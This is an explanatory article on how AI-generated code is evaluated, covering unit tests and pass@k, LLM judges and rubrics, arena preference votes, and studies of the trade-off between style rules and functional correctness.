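# Judging AI-generated code with rubrics: execution evidence, visual fidelity, and correctness against style

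## What is being judged, and with what evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a description in plain words. The result may be a single function, a repair to an existing project, or sometimes a whole working website. Evaluating that code means deciding whether it is good, or which of two attempts is better. The companies that build models do this constantly, to compare one version with the next and to train new ones. They can run the code against tests, ask people to judge it, or ask another language model to grade it. Grading by model is quick and cheap, but it relies on the other two methods. The grader can use test results as evidence, and evaluators usually compare its grades with human choices to decide whether to trust them.

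### Unit tests and pass@1

A unit test is a small program that runs code with a known input and checks the output. If a function should add one to every number in a list, a test could call it with [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns [2, 3, 4]. Code is functionally correct if it does what the user asked for, and researchers usually measure this by whether it passes a set of unit tests.

Before 2021, researchers mostly compared the text of generated code with a reference solution, using scores such as BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases. But many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily, and they argued for running the code instead. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7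 tests each.

The headline number from such a test set is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt, where solving means passing every test. Models answer with some randomness, so one attempt per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c attempts that passed, and worked out the chance that at least one of k attempts, picked at random, would pass:

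$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that all k picks come from the n − c failures. When k = 1, the expression reduces to c/n, so a problem on which 50 of 200 attempts pass contributes 0.25. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 is still in common use. *CodeForge-MA* (October 2026), a paper on training code-writing models, uses it as its primary metric.

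Passing tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. Suppose someone asks for a function that checks whether a number is even, and there are two tests, one expecting True for 4 and the other expecting False for 7. Here are two one-line answers.

```python
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0
def is_even(n): return str(n)[-1] in "02468"
```

Both pass, and both are right for every whole number, so adding more whole numbers to the tests would never separate them. Almost any programmer would still rather own the first. The second turns the number into text and looks at the last character, which takes a reader a moment to work out, and it will go wrong on the day somebody passes in 7.0, whose last character is a zero. (The two tests would also let through `return n == 4`, which is just wrong.)

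That last kind of failure was once common, and it is the fault of the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, which cut models' pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a well-known set of 500 real software issues. Engineers found material flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of the audited problems. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The audit covered only problems that one of OpenAI's models kept failing, so the percentage is weak evidence about the other 362.

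Better tests can fix both faults, but they help much less with the `is_even` problem, where the two programs behave alike and one is still worse. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. The task was to send every warning in a C++ project through a new helper, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same output either way, but if someone later changes where the helper writes, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination.

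METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives some idea of how much tests can miss. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the same projects had already merged. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug or broke something else, even though they had passed the tests. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the figure should not be taken as an estimate for current models.

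### A book review page

The gap is wider for web pages because people judge them partly by eye. Suppose two models respond to a request for a book review page with star ratings and a genre filter.

Candidate A is plain, with black text on white, a genre menu at the top, and a list of titles, each with a short review and a row of stars. Selecting "mystery" shows only the mysteries. Candidate B looks professionally designed, with book covers, a careful colour scheme and a much more attractive genre menu. But selecting "mystery" in B still shows every book, because the code stores the chosen genre and never uses it.

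Someone who wants to use the page tonight will probably choose A, while someone who needs a mock-up for a client meeting might well choose B and expect the filter to take ten minutes' work. Pass@1 helps little here, partly because nobody has written hidden tests for a one-sentence request the user has just made up.

### The LLM judge and its rubric

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, in this case pieces of generated code. The first systematic study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), covered chatbot answers in general. It found that GPT-4's choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Software researchers quickly adopted the method. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of LLM judges in software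 engineering, 27 of them on generated code.

He and colleagues describe the judge as a function. Its inputs are the thing to be judged, the criteria, the type of comparison and, optionally, a reference solution. Its output is a result, perhaps with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The written set of criteria is the rubric. For the book review page, the criteria might include "choosing a genre updates the list", "each book shows a rating out of five stars" and "the text is easy to read against its background". Style criteria cover how the code is written rather than what it does, such as clear names, consistent conventions and useful comments. Some judges give a verdict on each criterion and then add them up, while a monolithic judge gives an overall verdict in one step.

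The two common methods are pointwise and pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each output alone. It might give A 6 out of 10 and, in a separate session, give B 8, and whoever runs the comparison infers that B wins. In pairwise judging, the judge receives A and B together and answers which is better, or that they tie.

In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (ten candidates make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950), while a pointwise judge needs only one pass per candidate. But Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is also subject to position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of the order in which it appears. A simple remedy is to ask the judge twice with the order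 swapped and count a win only when both verdicts agree.

### What the judge has to go on

At minimum, a judge has the request and the source code. It runs nothing and estimates from the text what the program would do. Nobody has to build a test suite or a place to run the code, which He and colleagues count as one of the method's attractions. The source is enough in principle to reveal the fault in candidate B, because the code stores the chosen genre in a variable and never uses it. But this is easy to miss in a file of several hundred lines with sensible-looking names.

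Execution evidence is anything learned by running the code. Test results are the most familiar kind, and their value depends on the tests. A test that picks a genre and counts the remaining books would fail B, but one that only checks for a genre menu would pass it. Logs and error traces record what the program printed and where it stopped. They are excellent evidence of a crash, but B doesn't crash, so its log would probably look as clean as A's.

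Screenshots help a judge assess visual fidelity, meaning how well the rendered page matches a given design or, if there is none, the look the request calls for. A judge can see from a screenshot that B is the better-looking page, but would have to guess from the source alone. The genre menu also looks fine in the screenshot, but a broken filter looks the same as a working one until somebody uses it.

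The last kind of evidence is the live program, which an interactive judge operates by clicking and typing before it decides. The judge needs two clicks to expose B, if it clicks on the filter and notices that the list hasn't changed.

In practice, evaluators combine these kinds of evidence. Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode graders run tests on the submitted change, along with the project's own build and style checks. They also have a language model assess the change against written instructions covering qualities that tests don't capture.

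### How arena sites collect votes

To check a judge's verdicts, researchers need human verdicts on the same outputs. Most large collections of these come from arena sites, and the most important for web pages is WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in *WebDev Arena* that a user types a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", two models each produce a web app, and the user tries both and votes. The site hides the models' names until the user has voted, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings.

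The recorded choice is a preference label. On WebDev Arena, 36.6% of votes went to the first output, 37% to the second, 7.8% to "tie" and 18% to "both bad". Vichare and colleagues attribute the large "both bad" share to apps that failed outright, for instance because the model imported a nonexistent library. Researchers who use only three labels (A, B or tie) usually count "both bad" as a tie.

The site turns votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength s, so that s₁/(s₁ + s₂) is as close as possible to how often model 1 beats model 2.

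Such votes are plentiful and come from people who wanted something built, but many of the requests are short or repeated. Half were 11 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), so voters had to fill in most of the specification according to their own taste. Many users clicked a sample prompt on the front page; a request for a clone of the code editors VS Code or Cursor appeared 4,189 times. Removing duplicates cut the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking of models.

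A label also doesn't record the voter's reason, so a vote for candidate B could come from someone who tried the filter and forgave its faults, or from someone who never touched it. Arena, the company behind the site, has since tightened the procedure somewhat. In November 2025 it launched a rebuilt site with a new leaderboard that excludes the old votes, according to InfoQ's *Code Arena* (2025). Arena explains that voters there compare the two apps on functionality, usability and fidelity as well as on design and taste, and can see the source code and a live preview. By July 2026 the voting buttons appeared only after the user had previewed both outputs, according to Arena's help page, but a user can open a preview without testing a filter. The new leaderboard had reached 391,241 votes on 90 models by June 19 (Arena, 2026).

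### Agreement and chance

A judge is usually scored by its agreement rate, the share of pairs in which its verdict matches the human preference label.

An agreement rate means little without the rate that blind guessing would reach. With two labels this is one half, since a coin toss matches the human choice half the time whatever that choice was. Three labels are less tidy. If a share p of the human labels is A, B or tie, and a judge that ignores the outputs gives those same answers with shares q, then it will agree with people at a rate of

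$$p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_{tie}\, q_{tie}$$

A judge that picks at random among A, B and "tie" should agree with the human labels a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues use this kind of baseline, which is 33% with ties and 50% without. But a judge can do better by never answering "tie" and choosing randomly between A and B. It then scores (1 − t)/2, where t is the share of ties in the human labels. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), people preferred the first page in 269 cases and the second in 276, and called 109 a tie, so t is one sixth and this strategy scores 41.7%. With WebDev Arena's mix, where about 26% of votes were ties of some kind, it would score about 37%. A judge with 45% agreement might therefore be well above chance on one set of labels and barely above it on another, and a rate that leaves out ties is not comparable with one that includes them.

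A judge also shouldn't be expected to match the users' raw votes in WebDev Arena much more often than experts do. When two experts relabelled 100 of the original pairs for Li and colleagues, they matched those votes 53% of the time with ties included and 77.4% without.

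## Finding out what people value in generated code

Anyone writing a rubric needs at least a reasonable idea of why people prefer one output to another, and can't get that from preference labels alone. Researchers have asked people what matters to them in general, asked voters to explain particular votes, and analyzed hundreds of votes to find the qualities that best predict them. The third method is the most complicated, but researchers can also apply it to an LLM judge's choices and compare the results with those for people.

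### Asking people directly

*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people at a partner company about what they want from a generated web app, asking each to rank nine aspects of quality by importance. It kept 141 of the 899 responses, dropping everyone who had finished in two minutes or less.

They turned the rankings into weights with a Borda count, in which each aspect earns points for its place in each person's list and its weight is its share of all the points. The published figures correspond to 8 points for first place, 7 for second, and so on down to 0 for ninth. If people shared no priorities, each aspect would get about 11.1%, while an aspect that everyone ranked first would get 22.2%.

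| Aspect | Everyone (141) | Developers (23) | Operations staff (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions match the request | 13.8% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Content matches the request | 12.5% | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Content quality | 12.1% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Code quality (including errors) | 12.0% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Performance | 11.5% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Accessibility | 9.9% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Look matches the request | 9.7% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
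| Maintainability | 9.6% | 11.2% | 9.0% |
| Visual quality | 9.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% |

Function ranks first and visual quality last, but the consensus is weaker than this order suggests. Function's weight of 13.8% corresponds to an average rank of about fourth out of nine, and visual quality's 9.0% to just under sixth. Priorities also vary by job. Developers gave maintainability 11.2%, while legal staff gave it 6.8%. Designers gave visual quality 20.8%, though only two designers took part.

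The bigger problem is that respondents ranked phrases on a questionnaire without seeing any web pages. Someone who sincerely ranks visual quality last may still choose candidate B, the attractive book review page with the broken filter, when they see the two pages side by side.

A little evidence comes from actual choices. *PerceptUI* (2026) compared judges that see only screenshots with the human choices collected for WebDevJudge, and all of the judges agreed poorly with people. The paper suggests that some choices depended on how well a page did its task or responded to the user, which a still image can't fully show. That would fit the survey, but the judges may also be bad at telling which page people find attractive.

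### Reasons attached to a vote

People can better explain their choice between two programs when they have just compared them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that runs programs from two models and lets users click through them or edit the code before voting. Over five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations, of which 4,731 had a vote, at least two turns and code that someone had run. In addition to the overall vote, users could vote separately on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and user interface design (UI/UX).

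Votes like these could show trade-offs directly. If someone prefers A for correctness, B for UI/UX, and A overall, then correctness probably outweighed looks in that case, and a few thousand such votes would show how often that happens. The paper reports no results by aspect, so it doesn't show which of the five tends to decide the overall vote. The labels are still useful. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) passes them, together with the votes, to a language model that writes guidance for a judge.

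Zhuo and colleagues report that 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running interface lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice an ugly page or a broken button but too short to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain, which limits what the votes can reflect.

One case study follows a user who asked for an event planner. The user first filled in the form with a placeholder event to see whether it worked, then complained that the interface was boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. This is only one user, but the order seems natural, since people have little reason to improve the look of a form that doesn't work. The same person might therefore vote on function in the first round and on appearance in the second.

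Zhuo and colleagues also had two experienced programmers vote on 470 of the conversations without seeing the original votes. Their votes matched the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and each other's 83.2% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to how people interacted with the programs. Often both programs ran but handled inputs or errors differently, so the vote depended on what the programmer tried.

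### Working backwards from choices

If voters give no reasons, a researcher can still measure the qualities of the two options and see which qualities are associated with winning. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) did a simple version of this. Developers chose between answers from ChatGPT and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and also rated the answers. They tended to choose the more readable and informative answers, and correctness had little to do with their choices.

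The study suggests that correctness decided few choices because both answers were often correct. The developers may still have cared about correctness, since a quality that rarely differs between the options can't decide many choices, however much people care about it.

The most developed version of the method is TRACE, short for Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used it to compare developers with 13 judges on about 500 pairs from each of three settings:

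- **Code completion.** The pairs come from *Copilot Arena* (2025), an extension for the VS Code editor that offers two completions at the cursor and records which one the developer accepts. It has collected over 11,000 such choices.
- **Instructed edits.** In EDIT-Bench, a developer highlights some code, says how to change it, and picks one of two edited versions.
- **Chat.** These come from the general Chatbot Arena. Mittal and colleagues kept single-turn coding requests where both replies contained code in the same language, and three annotators checked them by hand.

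The two candidates typically differ by 5 lines in completion, 9 in edits and 123 in chat, so it makes sense to treat these settings separately. Another reason to do so is that *Copilot Arena* found that preferences varied considerably with the type of task, though they were steady across programming languages.

Mittal and colleagues next looked for candidate criteria, which they call rubric items. GPT-4o read batches of pairs from each setting and described how the two responses differed. Separately, three engineers read 30 pairs per setting and explained their preferences. A language model then merged the overlapping descriptions into ten items per setting, each with a high end and a low end. For "explicitness and clarity" in completion, the high-end example is `user_count = len(users)` and the low-end example is `uc = len(u)`.

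Some items are a strange fit, such as "engagement and user interaction" on the list for code completion, which involves hardly any interaction. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid obvious dimensions such as clarity, but some form of clarity still ended up on all three lists.

GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on every item, giving −1 if the first candidate had more of the quality, 1 if the second did, and 0 if they had it equally. It scored each pair in both orders, and an item's score became 0 if the answer depended on the order.

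Finally, Mittal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a choice between two options. In simplified form it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{second chosen})}{P(\text{first chosen})} = \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \dots + \beta_{10} s_{10}$$

where each s is the score on one item and each β is the weight that best fits the choices. They fitted it once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's choices, using the same scores every time. The measure of misalignment on an item is the judge's β minus the developers' β. A positive gap means that the judge overweights the item compared with developers, and a negative gap means that it underweights it.

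### Reading a coefficient

Suppose developers' coefficient for clarity is 0.5. If two completions are equal in every other way, the odds that a developer chooses the clearer one are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. GPT-5's measured gap from developers on clarity in completion is −0.500, so its coefficient would be zero, and clarity would not affect its predicted choice.

One pair of completions from the data shows two gaps together. The task was to count, for each day, the consecutive earlier days on which the share price was no higher than that day's. The first completion looped over all the days. The second set the first day's answer explicitly, with `out[0] = 1`, and started its loop on the second day. GPT-5.1 scored the second completion higher on clarity and the first higher on "functional and logical alignment", an item on which GPT-5's gap is +0.574.

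Both gaps make GPT-5 more likely than developers to choose the plain loop. Together they lower its log-odds of choosing the explicit version by 1.074, which multiplies the odds by 0.34. If 70% of developers would choose the explicit version of such a pair, the fitted model predicts that GPT-5 would choose it 44% of the time. The developer in this case chose the explicit version. Of the eight judges whose verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, five chose the plain loop.

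The example also shows that item names can mislead. GPT-5.1 marked the explicit version down on functional alignment for handling the first day separately, which strays from a minimal pattern but isn't a bug. The model scores the code by reading it, without testing it, so "judges overweight functional alignment" does not mean that judges give more weight than developers do to whether code works.

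### Where judges and developers differ

Across the three settings, Mittal and colleagues find that the pooled judges differ significantly from the developers on 8 of the 30 items. When they compare each judge with the developers on each item, they find 35 significant gaps. The table shows the items behind their main findings, with the individual judges' significant gaps.

| Setting | Item | Judges | Gap |
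|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | 4 | +0.52 to +0.69 |
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | 5 | −0.92 to −0.50 |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | 3 | −0.53, −0.43, +0.49 |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | 4 | +0.28 to +0.36 |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | 3 | −0.74 to −0.63 |

For code completion, Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges rely on what they can check in the code block itself, such as whether the logic is coherent. A developer about to insert the code into a file also knows the team's conventions and will have to read the result later. These are plausible reasons to care more about clear names, though the regression can't confirm them.

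They offer a similar explanation for edits. Judges seem to assess whether the model made the requested change and kept it small, while developers welcome edits that make the code easier to read. The evidence is weaker for edits, since one of the three judges with a significant gap, Skywork Critic, errs in the opposite direction.

In chat, judges give too much credit for explaining the code and too little for fitting the solution to the problem. The paper's example of highly domain-specific code uses a B-tree index, which suits key lookup, while the generic version stores the keys in a list. According to the abstract, judges prefer longer explanations, while people prefer shorter ones.

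Mittal and colleagues group the 30 items into 16 themes and match 11 of the themes to established software engineering criteria, such as modularity and error handling. At least one judge is misaligned on 6 of those 11.

The judges, none newer than 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, several models trained specifically for judging, and two small reward models (models that give a response a numerical score). The best judge in each setting agreed with developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chats and 56% of edits, where guessing would get 50%. Those rates count only verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed. Newer judges may make different mistakes, so the method is likely to stay useful for longer than these numbers.

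### How far to trust the gaps

Five hundred pairs is a small sample for this purpose. Even when an item separates the candidates in half of the pairs, the standard error of its coefficient is at best about 0.13. A gap of 0.6 is much larger than that, but the smallest significant gaps, around 0.24, are not. Preferences about code may also be unusually weak. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the share of near-ties between models is 41% in BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena. It takes over 1,000 votes to distinguish a 55–45 preference from an even split nine times out of ten.

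The count of 35 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 judges and 30 items make 390 comparisons, and a 95% test would flag about 20 of them by chance. In edits, 6 of 130 comparisons reached significance, roughly the number expected by chance alone.

The gaps in completion and chat cluster on a few items and point the same way. Random error in individual judges wouldn't explain this, but error in the developers' coefficient would, because every judge's gap uses the same human estimate. If these 500 choices happen to overstate how much developers value clarity, all 13 judges will seem to undervalue it. Pooling the judges doesn't remove that error, but collecting more human votes would reduce it.

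The coefficients are also hard to compare because they reflect consistency as well as priorities. The human choices come from many developers with different tastes, some of whom were surely in a hurry, and that inconsistency shrinks all their coefficients. A single consistent judge could have exactly the same priorities as the average developer and still seem to overweight everything. But consistency can't fully explain GPT-5's results in completion, where its coefficient is higher than the developers' on one item and lower on another.

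Using a language model to score the items probably biases the results in the same direction. When Mittal and colleagues repeated the scoring, the two runs correlated at 0.91, so GPT-5.1 scores consistently, but it could be consistently wrong about what developers notice. If it scores a quality more as GPT-5 would than as a developer would, its scores will predict GPT-5's choices better and inflate the judge's coefficient. The findings that judges overweight functional alignment and explanation are therefore somewhat more doubtful than the finding that they underweight clarity.

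That finding is strongest in completion, where Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer accepted the second of two suggestions, because people sometimes accept the first without looking at the other. This filter removes many careless choices, but it also removes cases in which the developer compared both and rightly preferred the first. Since the second suggestion always wins in the remaining data, a regression with a constant term could predict every human choice from position alone. The completion coefficients are informative only if the fit leaves out that term or shuffles the order within each pair first.

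The model is also linear, as Mittal and colleagues acknowledge, so each item adds the same amount regardless of the others. People's real choices probably don't work that way. Clear variable names matter in a program that runs but hardly at all in one that crashes, yet a linear model counts them equally in both.

Even a perfect fit would show only which qualities correlate with winning. Clearer code may also have more comments, or may tend to come from a model that is better in ways none of the ten items measures, and the coefficient for clarity would include some of the effect of those differences. Testing whether clarity itself changes the choice would require renaming only the variables in a single completion and having developers pick between the two versions.

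## When correctness and style pull apart

A demand for better-written code can make the code less correct. A programmer who has to split a working function into smaller pieces may break it along the way, and so may a language model. This matters to anyone who puts style criteria in a rubric, because developers may well train models to score highly on it. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, measured how much correctness models lose when they also have to follow style rules, and then estimated how much each of the two counts with people. (The first version, from October 2025, had the title *Vibe Checker*.)

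### Thirty rules that a program can check

SWE-IF (Software Engineering Instruction Following) takes most of its rules from Ruff, a linter that flags style violations in Python code without running it. Zhong and colleagues started with Ruff's more than 800 rules, merged those that overlapped, and dropped those that apply only to unusual code or that models follow easily. They then added a few rules about the text around the code, which a linter can't check. Each of the resulting 30 instructions has a checker that returns pass or fail. The grading doesn't use an LLM judge, so a judge's preferences can't affect the scores.

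| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style and conventions | 9 | No line is longer than 79 characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Each function has at most two branches |
| Documentation | 6 | Every docstring (the description at the top of a function) follows a named format |
| Error handling | 4 | The code uses `OSError` instead of its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | File operations use the `pathlib` library |

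Some of these are trivial to satisfy, such as breaking a long line. The limit on branches is much harder. Its default is two, and `for`, `if` and `else` each count as one, so this ordinary function already has too many:

```python
def label(scores):
    out = []
    for s in scores:
        if s >= 50:
            out.append("pass")
        else:
            out.append("fail")
    return out
```

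Here a model can get under the limit by writing `return ["pass" if s >= 50 else "fail" for s in scores]`, which is arguably an improvement. But it would have to split a contest solution with a dozen branches into several functions that pass values to one another, and it could make a mistake wherever they do.

Zhong and colleagues added the rules to two existing test sets. BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical tasks that use common Python libraries, and LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from programming contests. For each task, Claude 4 Opus went through the 30 instructions in random order and kept five that suited the task and didn't contradict each other. Two authors checked 500 of these choices by hand and found nothing irrelevant or contradictory.

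They then tested 31 models, none newer than 2025, in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the task and all the instructions in one prompt. In the multi-turn setting, it first solves the task, then receives the instructions one at a time and revises its code after each, and only the last version is scored.

### What the rules cost

The measure of lost correctness is the functional regression rate. If S₀ is a model's pass@1 on the original tasks and S_k is its pass@1 with k added instructions, then

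$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

OpenAI's o4 mini, for example, solved 80.95% of the LiveCodeBench problems without style instructions. After five rounds of style edits, its regression rate was 15.92%, so its pass@1 fell to 80.95 × (1 − 0.1592), or about 68.1%. That is a net loss of roughly 136 solved problems, although none of the instructions asked the model to change what the code does.

o4 mini is a bad case. On average, five instructions cost about 6% of correctness on BigCodeBench in the single-turn setting and 9% in the multi-turn setting. The corresponding losses on LiveCodeBench are about 7% and 10%. Individual models vary widely around these averages:

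| Regression with five instructions | BigCodeBench, single-turn | BigCodeBench, multi-turn | LiveCodeBench, single-turn | LiveCodeBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4% | 21.3% | 11.1% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.2% | 12.9% | 6.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | −2.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
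| o4 mini | 9.6% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 15.9% |

Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more of the BigCodeBench tasks with the rules than without them. The two Claude 4 models also lost much less in multi-turn editing than the two Claude 3.5 models did. Newer models seem able to overcome the tendency to break code while tidying it, so the figures for 2025 models probably overstate how much correctness late-2026 models lose.

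The results may also overstate how much an ordinary style guide reduces correctness. Zhong and colleagues dropped any rule that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time unless the rule lowered pass@1, which favored rules that break code. A few failures may also come from faulty tests. Some tests replace Python's `open()` function with a stand-in, so a program that follows an instruction to use `pathlib` bypasses the stand-in and crashes looking for a real file. Zhong and colleagues note this problem, but its effect on the average is small because library rules make up only 2.2% of the instructions on BigCodeBench.

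A more serious gap is that the multi-turn setting has no control. A model that rewrites a program five times has five chances to damage it, whatever the reason for the rewrite. To isolate the effect of the style rules, the experiment would need a comparison in which the model revises its code five times with no new rule to follow. Random variation is less of a worry, because pass@1 typically varied by about 0.2 points between runs when Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times each on BigCodeBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 50.5% to 47.8% in the multi-turn setting is far larger.

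### Following five rules at once

Even with this loss, the models did not follow all the rules. Zhong and colleagues report compliance with two scores. The instruction-level score is the share of instructions that the code satisfies, and the task-level score is the share of tasks in which the code satisfies every instruction.

Claude 4 Opus satisfied 85.6% of individual instructions on BigCodeBench in the single-turn setting, but all five on only 46.75% of tasks. That 46.75% was the best single-turn result on BigCodeBench, and the best on LiveCodeBench was GPT-5's 40.95%. The drop from 85.6% is about what we would expect if each instruction had an independent 85.6% chance of success, since 0.856⁵ is 46%. Small failure rates on individual instructions are therefore enough to produce a low score on the full list, even if the model has no added difficulty with long lists.

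The failures are mostly in documentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 99% of the error-handling instructions on BigCodeBench but 52% of the documentation instructions. A rule such as "use `OSError`" applies to a few identifiable places in the code, while a docstring format applies to every function and has many small requirements.

Models usually follow more style instructions in the multi-turn setting, where the user asks for changes one at a time. The gain is 3 to 4.5 points at the task level on BigCodeBench and around 8 on LiveCodeBench. But models also tend to break somewhat more code in this setting.

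### How much each counts with people

Zhong and colleagues estimated what people care about using ratings from LMArena, as the Chatbot Arena site was then called. The site had calculated a rating for each model from more than 800,000 user votes on coding conversations. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them.

They gave each model a composite score

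$$a \cdot \text{IF} + (1-a) \cdot \text{Func}$$

where Func is pass@1 on the original tasks and IF is the share of tasks on which the model followed a single added instruction. They then varied the weight a between 0 and 1 to see which mixture best matched the ratings of September 18, 2025. For the BigCodeBench tasks, the best weight on style was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. It was 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

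Four models show what the composite gets right and wrong, with a set to 0.4:

| Model | Func | IF | Composite | LMArena coding rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 1467 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 49.4 | 71.4 | 58.2 | 1325 |
| o4 mini | 52.3 | 84.8 | 65.3 | 1428 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 50.2 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 1431 |

Qwen 2.5 Coder scores higher than GPT-5 on pass@1, but voters preferred GPT-5. A composite of pass@1 and IF ranks the two as voters did. However, it also places o4 mini eight points above DeepSeek V3, though voters rated those two almost equally.

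The paper's appendix lists enough data to recalculate the Pearson correlations. Across the 30 models that had a rating, correctness alone has a correlation of about 0.66 with the ratings, style alone about 0.70, and the best mixture about 0.75. The mixture therefore predicts the ratings only slightly better than style alone. Any weight on style from 0.2 to 0.7 gives a correlation of at least 0.73, so the difference between the two "best" weights matters little.

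The effect of a weight depends on how much the scores vary, so a = 0.4 does not mean that style is 40% of what people want. On BigCodeBench, the models' IF scores have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, compared with only 3.2 for pass@1. Even with a weight of 0.4, style therefore moves the composite more than correctness does. If the tests had produced a wider spread of correctness scores, the best weight would probably have been different, even with the same voters.

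BigCodeBench may not separate good models very well. GPT-5 scores 46.5% on it, below the much older GPT-4o's 49.8%, yet few programmers would conclude that GPT-4o writes more correct code. When a measure of correctness is this weak, a measure of style can predict the ratings better simply because it better distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

On the everyday tasks in BigCodeBench, style alone predicts the ratings better than correctness alone, by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation, but correctness alone is clearly the better predictor on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues infer that users care more about instruction following in day-to-day coding and more about correctness in competitive programming.

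That may well be true, but the data can't show it. Both comparisons used the same ratings, and nobody had separated the votes on contest problems from the rest. Only the tests and the set of models changed, the latter because seven models left too many contest problems unfinished. Pass@1 ranges from 22% to 85% on LiveCodeBench and from 38% to 53% on BigCodeBench, so the contest problems may just be a better test of general ability.

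The biggest limit is that the analysis compares whole models and doesn't explain individual votes. Newer models tend to be better at most things, including fixing bugs, explaining their code and formatting docstrings, so their IF scores would correlate with their ratings even if no voter had looked at a docstring. Few voters are likely to have asked for a docstring or a limit on branches. Researchers need data on individual pairs, as in the TRACE analysis, to learn whether style decided a particular choice. Even then, a linter can check only part of the clarity that developers seemed to value in that analysis. For example, `uc = len(u)` meets a 79-character line limit, but its variable names are unclear.

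### What maintainers would merge

Votes on a chat site are weak evidence of what people who have to maintain the code prefer. An open-source maintainer who accepts a change may read and repair it for years, and so has more reason than most voters to care how it is written.

In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. According to The Decoder, the projects were scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, all widely used Python tools. LeadDev reports that the rejection rate ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on which model wrote the changes.

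According to a summary on daily.dev, the average gap between the maintainers' merge rate and the automated grader's pass rate is 24 percentage points. Bad style explains only part of the gap, since some of the rejected changes didn't work. The summary also reports that the merge rate may be rising more slowly than the pass rate, though METR's evidence for this is weaker. If it is, part of the progress on such benchmarks comes from changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject.

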